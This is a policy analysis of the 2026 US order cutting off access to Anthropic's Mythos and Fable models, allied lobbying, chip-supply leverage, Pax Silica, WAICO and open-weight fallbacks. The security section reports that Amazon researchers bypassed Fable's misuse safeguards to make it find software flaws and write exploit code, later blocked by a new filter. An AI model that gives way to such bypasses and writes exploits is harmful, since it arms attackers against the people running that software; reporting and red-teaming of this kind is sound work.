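Anthropic imposed the first restriction itself when it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but kept it off general sale. A company official quoted in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) said the model could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities", and it could also write the code to exploit them. Anthropic's previous public model had found about 500 unknown flaws in open-source software. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations, mostly American, so that they could repair their software first.

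British testers had better access than British companies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an evaluation of Mythos Preview that month. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, which it did in three of ten attempts.

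In early June allied access seemed to be improving. Anthropic was widening Glasswing to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, and after weeks of talks it offered Mythos to the EU. On 9 June it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable, which had strong safeguards against misuse, went on general sale. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. The US government and AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards.

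Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person (News Times, 2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. DiMolfetta (2026) reports that even parts of the National Security Agency, America's signals intelligence agency, lost access to Mythos.

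Bloomberg published the letter, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the company's account from the same day.

### The security case and its critics

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

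Anthropic disputed that this was dangerous, saying in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, but Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, noted in July that it was still unclear whether any third party had checked the claims against Fable.

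Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, defended the order before Congress. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He also confirmed that the order hadn't gone through a review by other departments, and said it didn't need one.

A government has good reason to act before it finishes investigating if it thinks the safeguards on a hacking tool have failed. The scope of the order is harder to defend. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to every foreigner. The essay also argues that using a model over the internet may not count as an export at all, because the user receives only the model's answers. The government could reply that a rival can collect enough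 answers to train a copy. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

Some critics suspected that the government held a grudge against Anthropic. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rasser thinks an observer could reasonably conclude that personal animosity played a part. Animosity can't be the whole explanation, though, because the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* attributes the account of this request to an anonymous source who spoke to CNN. OpenAI agreed, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", a remark repeated in Axios' *Trump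 administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

### Britain asks for an exemption

The British government, then led by Keir Starmer, spent the weekend after the order lobbying for access. A source close to President Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. DW also reports that Washington rejected the request, but no published document records a refusal. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that American officials expected any relief to apply to every country at once.

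The order came just before the G7 summit in Évian, France. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of "model risk" when essential services depend on one supplier. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for broad access to American models. European and American officials discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", but TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* found no American commitment to it. RUSI says European leaders and the heads of the AI companies didn't discuss the order when they met at the summit.

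More than 80 cybersecurity experts also objected, signing an open letter that asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. DW later reported more than 170 signatories. They argued that the order took a good tool away from defenders while Chinese models kept improving.

### Access returns, to Americans first

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of organisations, including their foreign employees. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says that all the organisations were American. In the letter granting permission, which Axios and Reuters both saw, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios's *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

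The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable became available again worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with officials to restore its foreign partners' access to Mythos.

| Who lost access | To what | When it ended | When it returned | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | Fable 5 | 12 June | 1 July | Commerce letter and Anthropic's statements |
| Listed American organisations | Mythos 5 | 12 June | From 26 June | Letter seen by Axios and Reuters |
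| The EU's cybersecurity agency | Mythos 5, offered in early June | 12 June | September | Press reports |
| British safety testers | New models before release | By September | October, if companies agree | Mostly anonymous officials |

### Who chooses the customers

In July CNBC reported that the lists of partners for Anthropic's and OpenAI's most powerful hacking models would need government approval. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* notes that CNBC's report relied on two unnamed people. A White House official replied that the government doesn't approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily.

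Both accounts could be accurate. President Trump's executive order of 2 June asked, but didn't require, developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. But Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't cooperate. After what happened to Anthropic, few developers would treat a White House request as optional. RUSI objects that a classified threshold determines which models the order covers, so a foreign government can't tell in advance which ones Washington will want to see before release. The EU can also demand access to models for evaluation, but it does so under published law.

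In August officials met technology companies to finalise the review process. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reports that the process covers only closed models, meaning those whose developers keep the weights private. Allies can therefore download open-weight models without waiting for an American review, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

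### The dispute over British testers

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. The Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations did get it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests.

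On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. An unnamed American official quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) said Washington wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

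If so, the policy had not stopped British testers from seeing models before release. AISI had worked on Fable 5 before its launch in June and on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. Perhaps American officials only insisted on testing models first, which would have done Britain little harm if the American tests were quick. It is also unclear whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because officials asked it to. The company didn't explain its decision, and the request became public more than three weeks after the launch.

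British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American systems. Wanting to repair the American systems first is understandable, but delay leaves the British ones exposed to flaws that American testers may already know about. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision on Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute was less surprised and expected more such decisions. He thought any British AI strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years was "unserious".

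The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed the request. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which carried Reuters' account, American developers can now give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the administration. They are not obliged to, so Britain again depends on their goodwill. Neither the administration nor the companies immediately confirmed the report.

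### How much the cut-off proves

An ally can lose access to a frontier model in an evening. The June order came without notice and took 18 days to undo. By comparison, Britain's original nuclear agreement required a year's notice.

The June order is much weaker evidence of how much harm a cut-off would do. The Next Web reported that hospitals, financial firms and researchers in Britain had built Fable 5 into their work, but the model had been on sale for only three days, so few of them can have depended on it. Anthropic's other models also stayed available throughout. An order that covered every American model, or one that came after two years of reliance, could do far more damage.

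### Allies and rivals under the same order

On 12 June the licence requirement was the same for British civilians as for Russian intelligence officers. The US government could have licensed British users separately, but Anthropic would still have had to identify them. That may be one reason officials preferred a global solution. Mythos 5 went only to known organisations, so it did not raise this problem, and the government allowed American organisations to regain access first.

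Allies ended up better off than rivals. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 in September, about three months after Anthropic first offered it, although by then American organisations had Mythos 5.1. The order was aimed at Chinese and Russian spies, but it did the most harm to countries that had chosen to rely on American AI. China had less to lose because it has capable models of its own.

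### Whether protest worked

There is little sign that allied protest ended the June restrictions. The 26 June letter credits "significant progress" in Anthropic's dealings with the government. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and had promised to work with officials on standards for future releases. Britain's request failed, and everyone regained access to Fable on the same day. Complaints from allies and experts may have sped up the talks, but American businesses had also lost access to the models and had at least as much influence in Washington.

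Protest is a more plausible cause of the October reversal. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, cites the Telegraph's report that the reversal followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Britain was asking for much less this time, since only a few government experts were involved, and it had something to offer in return, because AISI finds faults in American models that American developers would like to know about. But British officials had an interest in taking the credit, and the administration was becoming more interested in safety anyway. Two days before the Telegraph's report, President Trump's AI task force had told developers to report security incidents.

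### What allied governments did next

Allied governments mostly sought both more American AI and more AI of their own. On 1 July a European Commission spokesman said the Commission wanted to intensify talks with Anthropic about Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. He also said that EU law was "not up for negotiation". The EU and several European governments had just joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked that trusted partners help set the controls instead of having them imposed.

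In July the European Commission published a plan on AI and cybersecurity to improve its own testing and arrange secure access to advanced models. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* expects Europe to move its national security data gradually to home-grown systems while businesses keep using American ones. France's domestic intelligence agency said in June that it was replacing the American data company Palantir with a French supplier, and its German counterpart has made a similar change. Such decisions usually take longer than a few weeks, so the June order probably reinforced an existing trend. If that trend continues, national security will be the field in which European governments trust America least with AI, although they have trusted America more in that field than in any other since 1949.

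Britain already had a £500 million fund for domestic AI developers. Around the time of the June order, a group of companies including BAE Systems announced plans for a "fully sovereign" British frontier model. Yet in October the government was preparing to use frontier AI to defend its departments against cyberattacks. Britain had no frontier model in June, so unless the new project succeeds quickly, those defences will probably run on a model that another government can switch off.

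## What leverage allies hold through the chip supply chain

American AI models run on chips that the United States can't make by itself. Most of the processors come from Taiwan and most of the fast memory they use comes from South Korea, and factories in both places use Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals. America's non-nuclear allies in the Cold War had no comparable leverage over the nuclear umbrella. West Germany and Japan could have closed American bases, but American warheads didn't need anything that only they could supply.

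### From design to data centre

American companies such as Nvidia design most AI chips, using American software, and pay a contract manufacturer to make them. Taiwan's TSMC had a record 72.5% of the contract market in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung came next with 5.9%, and China's SMIC had 5.4% (蘇, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, 2026). These figures cover all kinds of chips, and TSMC's share of the most advanced ones is probably higher.

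TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Glass absorbs this light, so the machines guide it with mirrors, which only Germany's Zeiss makes. ASML and Zeiss control chokepoints, steps with so few suppliers that those suppliers can halt the rest of the chain.

Japan's Tokyo Electron makes machines that add and remove layers of material on the chip. Japanese companies also supply more than half the market for 14 critical materials and about 75% of high-end photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the circuit pattern. Those shares come from an anonymous website, pq-cybarg's *The two-sided chip-chokepoint war*, so they are rough at best.

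An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly. In the second quarter, South Korea's SK hynix earned 50% of the world's HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18% (Jie, 2026, *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*). Factories, many of them in Taiwan, then join the memory and processor in one package, which goes into a server.

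Taiwan has perhaps the strongest position in the chip supply chain, but would find it very hard to use against Washington because it relies on American support against China and has had no defence treaty with the United States since 1980. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that TSMC has become more open about its bargaining power, but that is the company's power over its customers rather than Taiwan's power over the United States.

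### If South Korea stopped its memory exports

If Washington cut South Korea off from frontier models, Seoul could retaliate by banning exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for American AI chips. The ban would have to cover shipments to the Asian factories that package those chips. In September, for example, 22% of South Korea's HBM exports went to Malaysia.

The models would keep running, because the chips in data centres already have their memory. Packaging would also continue until memory stocks ran out. There seem to be no public figures for those stocks, but they are probably small, because memory was scarce throughout the industry in 2026.

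To illustrate the timing, suppose that stocks and half-finished chips last three months, and that American computing power would otherwise double in a year, growing by the same amount each month. After the third month, only Micron's 18% of the memory arrives.

| Months after the ban | Computing power without a ban | With the South Korean ban | If no new chips arrived at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
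| 3 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| 6 | 150 | 130 | 125 |
| 12 | 200 | 139 | 125 |

After a year, American developers would have 31% less computing power than they had planned, but 39% more than when the ban began. Training would probably slow first, because each new generation of models tends to need a larger cluster. Developers could keep training on schedule by using chips that would otherwise serve paying customers, who would then get slower or more expensive service. The loss would be greater if computing power would have more than doubled that year without the ban.

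The American order of June 2026, by contrast, cut off foreign users the same day. On these assumptions, a memory ban imposed that evening would not have affected American data centres before the order ended. The threat would work better against a long exclusion from AI.

The immediate cost to the South Korean companies would be smaller than their importance suggests. SK hynix's revenue passed 100 trillion won, about $75 billion, in the third quarter of 2026, with an operating margin of 80% (Hsiao, 2026, *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*). But the investment bank Bernstein estimated from export statistics that the company's HBM sales were only $7.6 billion, about a tenth of that, and that Samsung's were $8.7 billion (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). Losing all their HBM sales would cost the two companies about $16 billion a quarter.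 They could recover some of that by making ordinary memory instead, as SK hynix did earlier in the year when its newest HBM was delayed.

The lasting damage could be much worse. SK hynix has long-term agreements with 14 major customers, which would have good reason to pay Micron to expand. The government would also have to make its most profitable companies break their contracts. guywj notes in *The Limits of Leverage* that Western governments have no established way of getting companies to do this. Even the Dutch government, which worked closely with ASML, was surprised by how many machines the company shipped to China in 2023 under Dutch licences.

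A Dutch ban on new EUV machines would take longer to have an effect, because the machines TSMC already owns could make chips for years. Withdrawing the ASML engineers who work alongside customers' machines, and withholding spare parts, would do damage sooner. But the damage would fall first on factories in Taiwan and South Korea, countries that had not cut off anyone's access to AI.

### How Washington could answer

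The United States could withhold parts from ASML. An ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source for its EUV machines, and another in San Jose makes tools that find defects in printed wafers. ASML also builds the EUV machines under a US government licence that dates from research Intel helped fund in the 1990s. Without the light source, ASML could not make EUV machines for anyone, including American customers. Dylan therefore thinks a Dutch stoppage would lead to mutual destruction at best.

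American export rules also cover goods made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, the Commerce Department can control a foreign product if its maker used American technology or software. In October 2023, Washington used a related rule to require licences for some older ASML machines bound for advanced Chinese factories, however little American content they had. If South Korea banned memory exports to the United States, Washington couldn't use these rules to restore the supply, because they can't force a company to sell. It could use them to stop SK hynix from selling to China instead and to deny the company's factories American equipment, which would make the ban more expensive for South Korea.

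Brookings expects that Washington might also threaten tariffs under Section 232, a trade law that allows them on national security grounds. Tariffs on memory chips would raise the cost of American data centres, so South Korean cars might be a better target. Reagan made a similar choice in the 1987 chip dispute with Japan, when he put tariffs on Japanese televisions and power tools.

Washington could also attach conditions to the processors it sells to allies. Noetra, for example, a Japanese project developing AI for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. For South Korea, even a hint that some American troops might leave the country could outweigh $16 billion in lost sales.

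Dylan's case against relying on chokepoints rests on the Dutch-American talks of 2022 to 2024 over sales to China. Dylan offers other explanations for events that looked like signs of Dutch leverage. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own equipment makers first, which an American official called a "down payment" towards an agreement. Dylan argues that Washington wouldn't have done this unless it expected the controls to work. The two governments reached a deal in January 2023, but the Dutch controls came only in June, and Dylan argues that they had agreed this timetable in advance.

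These talks are good evidence that owning a chokepoint doesn't protect an ally from American pressure. They are weaker evidence about a supply ban, because the dispute was over whether ASML could sell to China, not whether it would sell to the Americans. Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* takes the opposite view, that the United States doesn't control the most important lever in the chip contest. It points out that the Dutch gave up billions of dollars in Chinese sales on the assumption that America would remain a reliable partner. If they stop believing that, they may be less accommodating next time.

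South Korean memory also fits Dylan's three conditions for leverage differently from ASML. Washington could replace some of the memory, whereas only ASML makes EUV machines. But a ban on HBM alone might well hurt the United States more than South Korea, at least at first. South Korea is least likely to meet the condition of being able to withstand escalation, because it depends on American protection against a nuclear-armed neighbour.

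### If the factories move to America

The allies' position will weaken if chip production moves to the United States. TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona, and in 2025 it raised its planned investment there to $165 billion. Taiwan could hardly stop deliveries from a factory in Arizona, and Washington might be able to order it to keep operating. Dutch and Japanese suppliers would keep their leverage for longer, because an American factory needs the same machines and chemicals as a Taiwanese one.

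If half of all HBM came from American factories and the rest from South Korea, the shortfall after a year in the example would fall from 31% to 19%. New factories take years to build, so South Korea's hold over memory wouldn't disappear quickly. But threatening to use it would give Washington and American buyers a reason to build American factories sooner. guywj points to China, which is investing heavily in its own EUV machines after losing access to ASML's. Some American officials likewise hesitated to use the foreign direct product rule because allies might respond by designing American parts out of their machines.

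### What Pax Silica promises

The United States wants allies to manage these supplies jointly with it rather than use them as leverage. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* lists seven original signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. India signed in early 2026 and the EU on 25 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). By August there were 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on expanding access to AI.

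The Pax Silica declaration, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, encourages partnerships on minerals, energy, chips and "frontier foundation models". The signatories say they will cooperate against unfair trade practices and protect sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern". They only "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, and they set no delivery dates, quantities or penalties. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, reports that the European Commission confirmed the declaration is not legally binding.

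Pax Silica therefore gives no ally a right to a frontier model. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia had all signed it six months before the American order cut off their users in June 2026, and the EU signed while the order was still in force. Asked about the order at that month's summit, a State Department representative told The National that American technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive" (*US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*).

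Members may still benefit in other ways. For India, the promise to try to provide access improved on a rule the Biden administration had announced in January 2025, which would have required licences to export advanced chips to India. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, wants Washington to also assure partners that it won't arbitrarily withdraw technology they have adopted. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, defends the initiative as the best available for its purpose but finds few tangible results after the June summit, one of which was a pilot scheme to speed up and track shipments through Panama.

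On 15 November, ten members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. They set up five working groups but imposed no immediate trade restrictions, according to *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026). They also agreed to cooperate against economic coercion and supply disruptions, the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). Although they had China in mind, a South Korean ban on memory exports would be hard to reconcile with that commitment.

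### Pooling the chokepoints

Supporters of chokepoint strategies can reply to Dylan that such strategies are weakest when one ally acts alone. The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* advises middle powers to build leverage in selected areas instead of making everything themselves. If several used that leverage together, the United States would have to replace Dutch machines, German mirrors, Japanese materials and South Korean memory at the same time. Micron could expand its memory production, but it would need some of those machines and materials.

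The extra suppliers brought in by pooling would mainly make the shortage harder to escape in later years, and would add less to the immediate damage. In the example, stopping all new chips would leave the United States with 38% less computing power than planned after a year, compared with 31% from the South Korean ban alone.

A coalition could also share the cost of lost HBM sales. Replacing all of that revenue would take about $65 billion a year, roughly half the cost of Leicht's joint frontier project, and members would pay only during a ban. They could stockpile processors beforehand, as Brookings recommends, to delay the harm from American counter-restrictions. But a fund could not replace American soldiers, and Washington could offer Japan or South Korea restored access to AI in return for leaving the coalition.

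Brookings, which opposes such threats, thinks that making the mutual dependence more visible would give both sides a reason for restraint. Washington might object even to that. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling partners that Pax Silica was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter's immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation, but its wording could also cover an allied chip coalition. It is unclear whether the department sent it.

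## What the United States and China can each offer

An ally that dislikes the American terms can get AI from China, whose companies publish models only a few months behind the best American ones. China can offer far less military protection, because it has avoided alliances for decades.

### Two unequal alliance networks

The military news site SOFREP used a State Department list to count 55 countries that the United States has promised to defend under seven agreements. The count dates from around 2017, when Montenegro joined NATO, and three more countries have joined NATO since. But about twenty of the 55, including Cuba, are included only because of the Rio Treaty, a 1947 pact for the Americas. A more useful count is the other NATO members plus Japan, South Korea, Australia, the Philippines and Thailand, which makes 36 allies. China has one long-standing defence treaty, signed with North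 Korea in 1961 and listed in the encyclopedia article *Defense pact*.

Brookings traces the American alliance network to the start of the Cold War, when Western Europe and Japan were weak and wanted protection. China was poor, and its alliance with the Soviet Union soon broke down. Since the 1980s, China has officially preferred looser partnerships. It also has territorial disputes with several countries, including India, Japan and the Philippines. As a result, many of the Asian countries that want a protector want protection from China.

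China's treaty didn't keep North Korea from building nuclear weapons. North Korea tested its first in 2006, and China voted for sanctions but kept the treaty.

Washington could offer new guarantees to the Gulf states. Several are Major Non-NATO Allies. That status gives them easier access to American arms but, according to the Stimson Center's *Assessing American Alliances Interactive Map Guide & FAQ* (2026), does not commit the United States to defend them. Qatar has received a stronger promise than most. In October 2025 President Trump signed an executive order promising to treat an attack on Qatar as a threat to American security, though a later president could revoke it.

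Thirteen months later, Qatar also gained access to chips. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) allows exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028. Up to 100,000 would go to Qatar's national AI company and the rest to American companies' data centres in Qatar. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI.) The deal sets rules for physical security, remote access and checks on customers, but the announcement mentions no limit on the models Qatar may train. Qatar has therefore received both a promise of protection and privileged access without publicly agreeing to forgo frontier AI.

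| | What the United States could use | What China could use |
|---|---|---|
| NATO members, Japan, South Korea, Australia | Stronger or weaker protection, early access to AI, trade | Open-weight models, trade |
| Gulf states | New defence promises, chips, data centres | Open-weight models, data centres, trade |
| India, Indonesia | Technology, finance, trade | Technology, finance, trade |
| North Korea | Very little | Protection, food, fuel |

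China could in theory offer new guarantees to friendly countries such as Pakistan or Laos, but neither is close to building frontier AI. Nearly all the middle powers most likely to try are either American allies or countries like India that don't want a protector, so China would have to influence them with technology and trade.

### What China offers instead

China's most useful offer is its open-weight models, which a country can run on its own computers without promising China anything. Brookings notes that their low cost weakens the commercial case for spending heavily on another general-purpose model. China may therefore already be discouraging some countries from building frontier AI without asking them to forgo it.

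China has also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, warning of an AI "monopoly". Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China* lists training, research partnerships and shared open-source models as WAICO's initial offer. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries.

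The agreement's published aims are broad. WAICO will promote cooperation and keep AI development "beneficial, safe and fair", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The ministry's summary mentions no amount of computing power that members will receive and no technology that they must give up. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. By then WAICO had 38 founding members, but China was the first to approve the agreement and the organisation was not yet fully operational, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

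Hardware is China's weak point because it has few advanced chips to spare, although Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese companies run data centres in South-East Asia and the Middle East. In June 2025 Kessler, the American export-control chief, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would probably deliver most or all of them within China. Its output has presumably grown since then, but so has Chinese demand. The United States has authorised more than 200,000 chips for Qatar alone, though over two years.

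### American AI packages

The American AI Exports Program, since renamed the American SI Exports Program, offers complete AI systems. Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), each group of companies must supply hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. American content should normally make up at least 51% of the hardware's value, and Americans must normally own at least 51% of the company that owns the model. An American company can also build a package around an allied country's open-weight model, but it can't use a Chinese one or hire a Chinese company to install the system.

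On 16 November the Commerce Department chose the first 33 groups, led by 19 companies including Microsoft and IBM. According to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026), American diplomats will offer the groups' packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", and the groups get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. From 30 November companies could also apply for support for a single deal without offering all five layers.

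These benefits go to the sellers. Under the terms, selection guarantees neither an export licence nor financing, and the foreign buyer gets no right to keep using a model. A buyer could therefore choose an official American package and still lose access as Fable's users did. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argued in June that the government should use the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would make anyway. Guaranteeing continued service would be one way to do that, since companies can't credibly offer such a guarantee by themselves.

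Under the programme, the United States doesn't ask buyers to forgo frontier AI either. In exceptional cases it lets a foreign "National Champion Enterprise" supply the main hardware or the models, but only in a package for that company's home country. A package for France could in principle include Mistral's models, but Mistral couldn't be the national champion in a package for Germany. An ally's laboratory would therefore get little American help in finding the foreign customers it needs to pay its costs.

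### How good a fallback open-weight models are

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier range from three to ten months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models take to match proprietary models' scores. Epoch AI (2026) uses an index that combines many tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

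| Measure | Date | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka: China's Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka: Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model | December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI: average since January | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla: length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*: public tests | May 2026 | 4–6 months |
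| *How far behind are open models?*: private tests | May 2026 | 8–10 months |

The private tests are probably the best guide to performance on unfamiliar work, because developers can't train their models on the questions. But their results, like Epoch AI's, are the oldest in the table and predate Kimi K3.1 Pro by months. A lag of three to eight months seems a fair estimate for late 2026.

A lag matters more when the frontier is moving faster. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, so the best closed model can handle tasks 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or about 1.74, times as long as a model that lags it by that much. If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lag would mean tasks about 2.8 times as long.

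Mozilla finds that either kind of model can do tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. That covers much of what a ministry or hospital would need after a cut-off, provided it had the chips to run the model, but the finding is less reassuring for cyber defence.

The fallback also depends on developers continuing to publish model weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists four important releases for 2023, all from America's Meta or France's Mistral, and four for 2026, all from the Chinese companies Zhipu and Moonshot. Mozilla's September ranking included a model whose developer had promised the weights but not yet released them. Governments may also intervene. The US government debated a ban on open models in the summer and decided against it, but *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) describes both the American and Chinese governments as tightening control over frontier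 models.

If Chinese companies had stopped publishing in December 2026, the best remaining new releases would have come from developers like Amazon, about six months behind the frontier. If everyone had stopped, then a year later an ally relying on Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been about 15 months behind.

### How a second supplier changes the bargain

A good fallback makes an ally less eager to build its own model. In the earlier illustrative calculation, American access is worth 400 a year to the ally, and building has an 80% chance of success. Suppose the ally thinks American access has only a 50% chance of lasting.

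| | Accept American access | Build |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback worth 200 | 300 | 324 |
| Fallback worth 300 | 350 | 344 |
| No fallback if access fails, because the ally has agreed to avoid Chinese models | 200 | 344 |

With the weaker fallback the ally should build, and with the better one it should accept. (The last row assumes that an ally that builds remains free to use the better Chinese fallback.)

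But the better fallback also reduces American influence, because a cut-off would now cost the ally 100 instead of 200. If Washington wanted the ally to forgo Chinese models as well as its own, it would have to offer at least 144 more a year to make accepting worthwhile. Chinese competition therefore makes it cheaper for Washington to obtain a pledge not to train frontier models, but much more expensive to obtain a commitment to use only American AI.

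Countries courted by two rival powers have gained from this kind of competition before. In 1956, the United States withdrew its offer to help finance Egypt's Aswan High Dam, and the Soviet Union later paid for much of it. But Egypt, unlike US allies, had no American security guarantee to lose.

The competition could also make each patron less willing to restrain its own side. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-month American pause that China didn't join could use up nearly all of that lead. He also thinks members of an agreement could have legal grounds to leave if a country outside it gained a realistic chance to overtake them. If Japan or Germany gave up frontier work, Washington would face a similar disadvantage, because the American side would have fewer laboratories and China would have as many as before.

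Chinese publication of model weights also weakens the safety case for allied restraint. An ally could keep a promise not to train frontier models and still download one that is three months old. To stop a dangerous capability from spreading, Washington would need China to agree to withhold the weights. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar despite their rivalry after India's 1974 nuclear test, when they and five other suppliers agreed on common limits for nuclear exports. The United States and China don't appear to have a comparable agreement on open-weight models.

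### Whether an ally could turn to China and stay protected

An ally seems to risk little by running a Chinese model on its own servers, and companies in allied countries already do so. Joining WAICO is more political, but Brazil, which belongs to the Rio Treaty, is a founding member. Kazakhstan has joined both WAICO and the American-led Pax Silica, although it has no American guarantee to lose.

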